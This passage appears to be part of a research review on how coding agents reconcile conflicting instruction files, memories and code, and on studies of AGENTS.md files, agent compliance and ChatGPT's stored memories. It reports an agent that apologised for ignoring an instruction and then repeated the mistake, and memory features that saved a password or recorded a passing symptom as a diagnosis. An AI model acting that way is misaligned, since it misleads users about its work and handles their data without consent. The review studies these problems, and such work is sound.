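The developer's request for a CSV export doesn't specify any of the disputed details, so ranking it first doesn't resolve the conflict. An agent could rank the other sources in a fixed order, most obviously with either the instruction file or the existing code first. It could also follow whichever source is most recent or most specific to the task.

Suppose the line about print() is two years old, and the code moved to the logging library and gained its two exports last year. The software saved the note about tests last month, and the developer pasted in her colleague's comment last week. The order in the second column is file, memory, conversation, code, and in the third column the code moves to the front.

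| Detail | File first | Code first | Most recent | Most specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | print() (wrong) | logging library | logging library | logging library |
| An order that fails to export | skip it (wrong) | stop and show an error | skip it (wrong) | unclear |
| File layout | one file per format | one file per format | one file per format | one file per format |
| Tests | none (wrong) | a test file | none (wrong) | a test file |

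In the second column, the file doesn't settle whether to write tests, so the agent moves on to the memory from the throwaway script. Recency also fails on tests because that misleading memory is newer than the test files. Specificity does better because both existing exports have test files, which match the task more closely than a general memory about the user. But it can't settle what to do about failed orders, because the pasted comment and the two exports all deal with exactly that case.

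Putting the code first gives the right answer in every case, but only because this shop has finished changing its conventions. If the shop had announced the move to logging this week and not yet converted anything, following the code would lead the agent to use print(). Following the most specific source would do the same, if that means the neighboring exports. Following either the file or the most recent source would correctly lead the agent to use logging.

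Always following the more specific instruction can cause a more serious failure. A company may forbid customer names in all logs, while an instruction file in the orders folder still requires logging full order details because someone was once tracking down a bug. The agent would then write customers' names to the log. A fixed ranking that puts the company's rule first avoids this.

Relying on recency also means assuming that the newest evidence replaces the rest. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) collects 541 cases where no fixed rule of that kind can determine the answer. In some cases the user wants different things in different contexts, in others the user keeps taking up and dropping a habit, and in the largest group the sources contradict one another.

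An agent would do better to start by identifying what kind of claim each source makes. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (2026) proposes, but doesn't test, a policy of deferring to users about their intentions and preferences, and to outside sources about facts such as versions and schedules. Xu and Wu would have agents follow the rules in the instruction file, such as running the tests before committing, but check its descriptions, such as the line about print(), against the code. In the half-converted shop, an agent that checked the version history would also find the recent decision to change.

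The existing test files give the agent good reason to doubt that the note about tests applies here, so it can write a test file and mention that it did. The agent can't tell from any ranking that the comment about failed orders was the warehouse colleague's opinion. Given the two exports, the developer probably doesn't want failed orders skipped, but the agent should still ask because a wrong guess could cause problems.

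## What repositories show about instruction files in practice

The shop's outdated line about print() is invented, and Xu and Wu wrote the outdated files in their experiment themselves. Public GitHub repositories can show how common such files are in real projects, because they contain the instruction files, their earlier versions, and often the commits that coding agents made while each version was in use.

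### A census of popular projects

In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) looked for AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md in 22,854 repositories on October 16, 2026. Each repository had at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity), had changed within the previous 90 days, and was written mainly in one of 13 programming languages. Of these repositories, 26.3% had at least one of the two files at the top level.

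These adopters differ from other software projects in popularity, programming language and subject. The share with a file rose from 23.2% in the least popular group to 59.6% among the 89 projects with the most stars. It was 13.0% for C projects and 40.8% for TypeScript projects. Projects about language models or agents made up 27.9% of adopters and 13.3% of comparable projects without the files. If adopters turned out to have fewer bugs, any of these differences could be the cause, so the controlled experiments described earlier are better evidence of what the files do.

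The adoption rate also depends on which repositories researchers sample. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, found instruction files in 66.2% of 500 more popular repositories and 50.2% of 500 less popular ones. But they drew both groups from projects that had already received pull requests (proposed changes) from coding agents.

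Zarzycki used Claude models to split the files into 341,852 statements and label each one. In the average project, 52.6% of the statements were rules, 29.8% were descriptions, and the rest were references such as commands and pointers to other documents. Most projects had at least one rule about code conventions (74.4%), about building the software (72.6%) and about how the agent should work (67.3%). Only about half had a rule about checking work before calling it finished (49.7%) or about writing tests (48.2%).

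Even when projects have rules on the same subject, those rules often differ. The percentages in this table are shares of the files that have any rule on the subject.

| Subject | Item | Require it | Prohibit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull-request descriptions | a test plan or proof of testing | 27.2% | 4.4% |
| Pull-request descriptions | links to related issues | 23.3% | 1.3% |
| Pull-request descriptions | disclosure of AI use | 5.7% | 1.9% |
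| Commit messages | a standard header, such as the Conventional Commits format | 36.7% | 1.8% |
| Commit messages | credit to the AI | 3.5% | 7.4% |

An agent that can't find a project's rule can't safely assume that the project wants what most projects want. Even on the single question of whether to credit AI, the more common rule for commit messages is the opposite of the more common rule for pull requests.

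Many rules had a stated scope. In 54.7% of projects, at least one rule was tied to a particular moment in the work, and in 53.7% at least one had an exception. Reasons were rarer, and 74.0% of the rules and permissions had none. A reason helps a later reader judge whether a rule still applies. If the shop's file said "Report progress with print() until we have a logging library", anyone who saw the library in use would know the rule no longer applied.

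The subject labels are only approximate. Zarzycki labelled 60 statements by hand before seeing the models' answers. Those answers matched his labels in 82–83% of cases on whether a statement was a rule or a description, but in only 43–50% on its broad subject.

### Two files in one project

Of the 6,006 adopters in the census, 2,388 had both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. Usually one file points to the other, but 598 projects kept separate text in each, and the two can conflict.

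Shanto and colleagues describe a conflict in Dawarich, a program that records where its user has been. Its AGENTS.md has an instruction to check JavaScript formatting with Prettier, while its CLAUDE.md requires a rival tool, Biome. The researchers compared 386 pairs of matching sections by hand and found that 16.1% gave different guidance. Some of those differences may be deliberate, since two agents can need different instructions.

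### Text that nobody on the team wrote

The census counted everything in a project's two top-level files as one instruction set. About a third of these sets (33.1%) contained recognizably generated or shared text, or began in a commit marked as an AI's work, so an agent should allow that some lines in AGENTS.md may not express what the maintainers want.

| Sign of where the text came from | Share of instruction sets |
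|---|---|
| Wording or headings typical of a set-up command such as /init | 15.8% |
| A block that a framework or tool inserted | 1.6% |
| A paragraph that also appears in at least two other owners' files | 3.4% |
| A first commit marked as an AI's work | 17.7% |

One instruction set can show several of these signs. The true share of generated text is probably higher, because some tools leave nothing to recognize, unlike Claude Code's /init, which leaves a standard opening line. Some of the inserted text is useful. For example, Next.js, a framework for building websites, adds a warning that its functions may differ from the ones the model learned in training.

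Developers edited 82.4% of instruction files that showed signs of being generated by a set-up command and 81.7% of other instruction files, so many teams have probably adapted the generated text.

Generated instruction files also tend to miss part of what developers would have written. Shanto and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, an old model, write instruction files and compared 278 pieces of the output with the developers' versions. The generated text preserved the developers' full intent in 19.4% of cases, preserved part of it in 61.2%, and left the topic out in 19.4%.

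### Differences between tools

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,303 files for three tools. It measured readability with the Flesch score, which falls as sentences and words get longer. Scores between 30 and 50 count as difficult.

| Tool | Files | Median length | Median reading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 922 | 485 words | 42.4 |
| OpenAI Codex | 694 | 336 words | 51.4 |
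| GitHub Copilot | 687 | 535 words | 44.4 |

Codex instruction files were shorter, although the code Codex wrote in those projects was slightly more complex. The researchers attribute the difference in length to the usual and recommended practices for each tool. That's plausible, but developers choose their own tools, and those who like short files may also prefer Codex.

Across the three tools, the most common subjects were testing (75.9% of files), implementation details (70.8%) and architecture (68.1%). Only 14.8% of files covered security and 14.5% covered performance, so agents have to infer most preferences about these from the code or general knowledge.

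The later census found that in projects where both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md had content, descriptions made up a larger share of CLAUDE.md, by 6.3 percentage points. Developers had changed 80.0% of AGENTS.md files after creating them, but only 67.7% of CLAUDE.md files. Many CLAUDE.md files only point to AGENTS.md and may never need an edit, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that Claude Code's users are more careless.

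### Neglected files and outdated lines

Estimates of the share of files never modified after creation vary widely. The census gives the lowest. An earlier study, *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025), found a much higher share, as did *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026), which covers a broader range of agent configuration files. The highest figure comes from company code. According to Xu and Wu, *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that developers at 441 company repositories never modified 73.8% of AI configuration files after first committing them.

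| Study | Files | Never changed |
|---|---|---|
| Zarzycki | AGENTS.md in popular, active projects | 20% |
| Zarzycki | CLAUDE.md in the same projects | 32% |
| *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* | 155 AGENTS.md files | 50% |
| *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* | 6,145 agent configuration files | 58% |
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | configuration files in 441 company repositories | 74% |

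The census covered only popular projects with recent activity, where more people are likely to notice a bad line. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, half the agent files were less than about four months old, so many had had little time to need a change. Age doesn't fully explain why they changed so little, though. Among files created since January 2024, the median agent file received 0.4 commits a month, compared with 0.75 for files that automate tasks on GitHub, such as running tests.

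An instruction file can be out of date even if it was edited recently. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that developers mostly add to these files and seldom delete from them, so the line about print() could still be there after twenty edits.

In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) used an existing documentation checker to find outdated names in instruction files. The program identifies names in a file, such as those of functions and scripts, that existed in the code when developers first committed the file, then checks whether they still exist. At least one name had disappeared in 82 of 356 public repositories (23.0%). In Dagu, for example, CLAUDE.md still referred to a function called runDAGs, which developers had apparently renamed.

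The 23.0% is a rough figure. When one of the researchers inspected 50 of the missing names, 32 were genuine errors, 12 were false alarms and 6 were unclear. If that rate holds generally, the share of projects with a genuine error could be closer to 15%. But the program also misses some errors because it ignores names that developers added to the file later. Treude and Baltes present the figure as a sign that the check is feasible, not as a precise estimate.

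Of the 18,048 names the program could check, 98.7% still existed. Much of an old file may therefore still be correct, and the code it describes may not have changed since the file was last edited. But the program can't detect an abandoned convention. It would find nothing wrong with the shop's line, because print() still works.

Busy projects also leave errors in place for a while. Xu and Wu describe a skill file at Supabase, a database company that had moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building interfaces. For 13 days after the move, the file still listed version 18 and contained an instruction to skip the newer patterns. For 24 days, an AGENTS.md file in Codex CLI's own repository contained an instruction to update a document that no longer existed. Maintainers corrected both files, so these cases can't show how long an error lasts when nobody notices it.

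### Common configuration mistakes

A file can have other problems even when every line is true. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) takes six kinds of mistake from 14 online articles and automatically checks files from 100 popular projects for them.

| Mistake | Files affected, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Repeating rules that automatic style checkers already enforce | 62 |
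| Making the file too long, with a threshold of 200 lines | 42 |
| Including specialized instructions that few tasks need | 35 |

The checks found 68 cases of the other three kinds combined: references to documents with no explanation of their purpose, contradictory instructions, and generated files that nobody had reviewed.

The researchers counted practices that the articles advise against, but didn't measure whether these practices do harm. McMillan's experiment found no significant difference in compliance between files of 25 and 500 lines, so the 42 long files may work well enough. Repeating a style rule is also fairly harmless while the rule and the checker agree. Contradictions and unreviewed files seem more serious, because they can give the agent a preference that nobody holds.

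People seldom discuss these problems in public. The researchers looked through 383 pull requests connected to the files and found 17 with a relevant discussion, only two of which were about problems of this kind.

### Whether agents' commits follow the instructions

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked instructions from real files against 6,541 commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex in 268 repositories. They matched each commit to the version of the file in force at the time.

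A language model extracted 14,902 possible instructions. The researchers kept the 6,552 that it judged to be explicit, actionable and possible to check from the resulting files. This excluded instructions such as "Run the linter", because a commit doesn't show whether the agent obeyed them. For each remaining instruction, another model wrote ten candidate checking scripts and ten pairs of made-up commits, with one commit in each pair following the instruction and the other breaking it. The researchers accepted a script only if it handled at least two pairs correctly and a second script largely agreed with it. That left 4,123 instructions, of which 2,053 applied to at least one real commit.

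Agents followed the average instruction in 59.8% of the commits it applied to, but few instructions were near that average. They followed 54.4% of instructions every time and never followed 37.3%. The table shows the larger instruction types and a few smaller ones.

| Type of instruction | Instructions checked | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Build and run | 62 | 70% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 64% |
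| Documentation | 340 | 60% |
| Security | 18 | 59% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56% |
| Testing | 270 | 49% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38% |
| Development process | 50 | 34% |

When the researchers left out instructions with few applicable commits, only the gap between implementation details and testing remained statistically significant. About a quarter of the instructions had just one applicable commit, so their result had to be 0% or 100%. But the split between "always" and "never" persisted among instructions with at least five applicable commits, 86% of which were at one extreme or the other.

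The scripts were often wrong. One of the researchers inspected 94 of them and found that only 67 correctly tested the instruction. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the file, such as a particular filename, as a requirement, which would understate how often agents complied. Other scripts reported compliance whenever they found no violation, which would overstate it if they ran on a commit unrelated to the instruction.

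Copilot complied with 66% of its instructions on average, Claude Code with 52% and Codex with 51%. Each agent had different files and tasks, which may explain the gap. The study also had no comparison without the files, so an agent that complied with a rule may have been copying the existing code or doing what it does by default.

Compliance isn't always desirable either. In the online shop, a script that checks the line about print() would count an export that used the logging library as a violation, even though the developer wants it to use that library.

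### The preferences behind a commit

A commit contains the changed files and a short message, but usually not the request that led to the changes. If committed code breaks a project rule, the agent may have ignored the rule, the user may have told it to make an exception, or the user may have rewritten part of the code by hand before committing it.

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that some developers choose not to commit their instruction files. Personal instruction files and the memories that Claude Code and Codex save also stay outside the repository. Researchers can therefore see a team's shared rules much better than its members' individual preferences.

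It can even be unclear whether an agent took part. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found signs of coding agents in 22.2% of 128,018 projects, with a high estimate of 28.7%. But users can turn off the marks that agents leave in commits, and some projects in the census prohibit them.

If the shop's developer merges the new CSV export without tests, the repository will show that they are missing, but not whether she wanted it that way, ran out of time or never noticed.

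## What stored memories, surveys and case reports show about users

Repositories reveal little about what individual users want, but some people have let researchers read what an assistant saved about them. ChatGPT users can download their data, including the messages in which ChatGPT wrote its memories. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed files donated by 80 regular users, most of them in Europe and the United States. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memory entries for 65 of them.

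### Who asked for the memories

Only 84 of the 2,050 entries (4%) followed a message with a word such as "remember", "store" or "forget". Larger analyses also found few explicit requests. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) studied 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that users had explicitly requested fewer than 5% of entries. Garimella's blog post *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* reports a share of 0.6% among 12,112 memories from 766 users. These two analyses may draw on the same collection of donated files, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Their figures probably differ because they identified requests in different ways.

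Users may welcome an entry they didn't explicitly request. Someone who types "give me metric units from now on" clearly wants the preference to last, but a search for words like "remember" would miss that message. None of these studies asked the donors which entries they would have approved.

### What ChatGPT saved

Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o label the content of each entry. The right-hand column of the table covers only people who had memories.

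| Content | Share of entries | Share of people with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| A mental state, such as a wish, plan, feeling or belief | 52% | 97% |
| Personal data, as European law defines it | 28% | 91% |
| Specially protected data, such as health or religion | 7% | 54% |

Wishes, goals and preferences were by far the most common mental states, making up about 38% of all entries. GPT-4o's labels are less reliable for personal data than for mental states. On samples that two of the researchers labelled by hand, GPT-4o agreed with them 74% of the time on personal data and 93% of the time on mental states.

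Garimella estimates that about 65% of memories contain nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user works. But 5.8% of memories, spread across 205 users, identified somebody else, such as a child, a spouse or a colleague. Some of these recorded colleagues' opinions of the user, which an assistant could mistake for the user's own preferences.

A few entries were plainly unwelcome. For example, when a student asked for help with database homework, ChatGPT saved the username and password from it. The counts are provisional because a model labelled the entries and Garimella calls the analysis a first pass.

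Zaman and Hoque report that ChatGPT sometimes stored a passing mention of symptoms as a lasting diagnosis. For example, if a user asked about one bad week of sleep, ChatGPT might permanently record that she has insomnia, and an assistant could then plan her travel around a condition she never had.

### How well conversations support the memories

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users said. They counted how many of a memory's words also appear in the user's history, and the figure depends heavily on how much of that history they included.

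| Text compared with the memory | Average share of the memory's words found there |
|---|---|
| The message that triggered it | 47% |
| That message and the user's earlier ones in the conversation | 63% |
| The same, plus earlier memories from the conversation | 70% |
| The user's full history, including earlier memories | 84% |

Longer texts contain more matching words by chance. The last two comparisons also include text that ChatGPT wrote. For instance, many memories begin with "User", and so do many earlier ones.

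In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o read each memory alongside the user's full history and judged whether the memory followed from it. It rated 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some entries got unfairly low ratings because their information had come from an uploaded file that GPT-4o couldn't see. Other low-rated entries were guesses that ChatGPT had saved as facts. For example, one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That is probably true, but the user might have been choosing music for a friend.

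A memory with a perfect rating could still be unsafe to use. For example, the shop's note about tests would count as directly stated, even though it no longer includes the limits on when it applies.

Exported memories also don't show whether ChatGPT ever used an entry or whether the entry changed an answer. These exports list separate items, which is an older form of memory. OpenAI says its newer version continually updates a broader summary instead. In a company example reported in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, a note about going to Singapore in July changes after the trip to say that the user went. This could prevent some outdated memories, but the article also reports that users can't see everything in the new profile, which would make the remaining errors harder to find.

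### Inferences that people rejected

Monteiro and colleagues asked 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to judge inferences drawn from their own conversations, since only the person concerned can say whether an inference about them is true. The researchers built a tool that used OpenAI's models to draw inferences from up to 100 of each person's most recent conversations. Participants chose six inferences that stood out to them, and the tool added others that it had scored as especially sensitive. Participants gave 215 ratings in total, then took part in interviews where they sketched who should have access to what.

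People were more curious than upset. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and they rated 77% of the inferences as accurate. Still, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one. Comfort was lowest, at 1.7, for inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, compared with 3.2 for those that were intrusive but expected. One participant hadn't expected anyone to be able to work out from her chats that she might be socially isolated, though she didn't say the suggestion was wrong.

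Several of the inferences that participants objected to were misattributed or overgeneralized:

| What had happened in the chat | What the tool inferred | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The user pasted in a job description while applying for the job | A detail in it was true of the user | Misattributed |
| Someone else used the same account | That person's messages described the account's owner | Misattributed |
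| The user made a single request | The user did this regularly | Overgeneralized |
| The user brainstormed for a course called "acting for business" | The user was interested in acting | Overgeneralized |

These cases show how such errors arise in real conversations, where people paste in text, share accounts and do homework, but the sample was small and partly selected for sensitivity, so it can't establish how common the errors are. ChatGPT might not have drawn the same conclusions. The tool also read only recent conversations, so it had little chance of finding outdated preferences.

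Participants didn't find every accurate inference acceptable. Of the 166 inferences they rated as accurate, there were 23 that they saw little use in the system knowing. Twelve people objected to inferences that crossed from one part of their lives into another, as when someone who used ChatGPT for work found inferences about their family. Participants were least willing to share inferences about their relationships and most willing to share those about their interests.

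### Remembered and inferred information

Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study rated only inferences, with no matching set of remembered facts for comparison. The study therefore can't show whether people mind an inference more than a memory of something they said, as one might expect.

The researchers argue that remembered facts and inferences need different controls. For a remembered fact, the main decision is whether to keep and use it. An inference may be false or rest on too little evidence, so the user also needs to see the messages behind it and be able to dispute it. Real products store inferences among remembered facts, as with the note about Nirvana, so users would probably need those controls for both.

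Participants wanted to correct false inferences, restrict accurate ones, and let some expire when a task ended. Their comfort also depended on who used an inference and why, averaging 3.75 when the AI company used it to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act on the person's behalf. The last figure is the most relevant to agents, although about half the participants found such tools too abstract to distinguish from advertising. Those who did distinguish them wanted to approve each action, as the traveller in the London example could.

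### Misunderstandings and workarounds

People can't correct a memory if they don't know it exists. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese users about ChatGPT's memory and found incompatible ideas of how it works. Some thought it lasted only one conversation. Others thought their chats went into the model's training data, and a third group correctly thought that software picks out points from chats and saves them. Many admitted they didn't know. One participant, an AI researcher, had never used the feature.

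The first mistake led some participants to start a new chat when the assistant kept following a bad instruction, because they believed this gave them a clean start. A new chat clears the conversation but not the saved memories. Deleting the old chat doesn't remove them either.

Others protected themselves by withholding personal details, disguising them or avoiding the feature. If someone changes her age or job before asking for advice, the assistant may save the false details and use them later, though the interviews didn't examine this.

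Editing and deleting memories don't cover everything users want. *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025) describes people who used chatbots to talk about their feelings. One wanted to block certain memories for a while and restore them later, because what a person is ready to hear can change. Another wanted the chatbot to keep everything. Software could satisfy both by suspending memories instead of deleting them. It could also suspend a cyclist's preference while her leg heals.

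Interviews like these are a good way to find misunderstandings that a researcher wouldn't think to look for. But they have too few participants to show how many users share a belief, and people may not use a control the way they say they would.

### Developers who check memories after something breaks

For *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers who regularly used coding agents on several projects, and went through their instruction files, conversation logs and saved memories with them. Eleven rarely looked at individual memories, and none maintained them continuously. Ten usually checked only when a result was wrong. One opened Codex's memory during the session and found more than a thousand lines, many of them details of how the agent had carried out earlier tasks.

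The developers largely agreed on what was worth writing down. Eleven wanted to keep knowledge they could reuse and leave out the details of how a task was done. All 12 distinguished in some form between personal, project and session preferences. But their habits didn't match these principles. When they changed projects, they typically copied their old context documents with little revision and expected the agent to interpret them correctly. Ten said this often led to unexpected behavior.

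Instruction files were also hard to supervise. As the files grew, 11 of the developers rarely read them in full and couldn't tell which rules the agent followed. Seven asked the agent to repeat what it remembered, but this shows only what the agent reports. Another developer said an agent ignored one of their instructions, apologized, and then repeated the mistake.

### Asking for approval before saving

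All 12 developers wanted the agent to ask before it saved a memory. The same researchers built MemoSync, which asks before saving a memory, shows which memories it plans to use for each request, and lets the user change the selection. They tested it with 132 people, who used a coding agent to build two rental websites over four sessions. A third used MemoSync, a third had memories that the agent saved automatically, and a third shared an editable text file with the agent.

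After each session, participants rated how closely each stored item matched what they wanted the agent to remember. The average was 88% with MemoSync, 78% with automatic memory and 66% with the text file. The text file scored lowest even though participants could edit it directly, perhaps because they lost track of its contents as it grew. MemoSync users also built better websites, and the extra checking didn't make the work feel more demanding.

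The ratings covered only items in the memory, so they didn't penalize a system for failing to save a preference. People may also have rated memories more generously when they had approved them themselves. Task performance isn't affected by that generosity, and it supports having users review memories.

Review was less successful at getting the scope right. After people reviewed memories with MemoSync, the stored scope matched what they wanted for 76% of items, which was better than the text file's 58% but not significantly better than automatic memory. The researchers suggest that automatic memory did well because the two websites were so similar that most rules from one suited the other. It wouldn't have that advantage with a developer who moves between a shop's website and a throwaway script.
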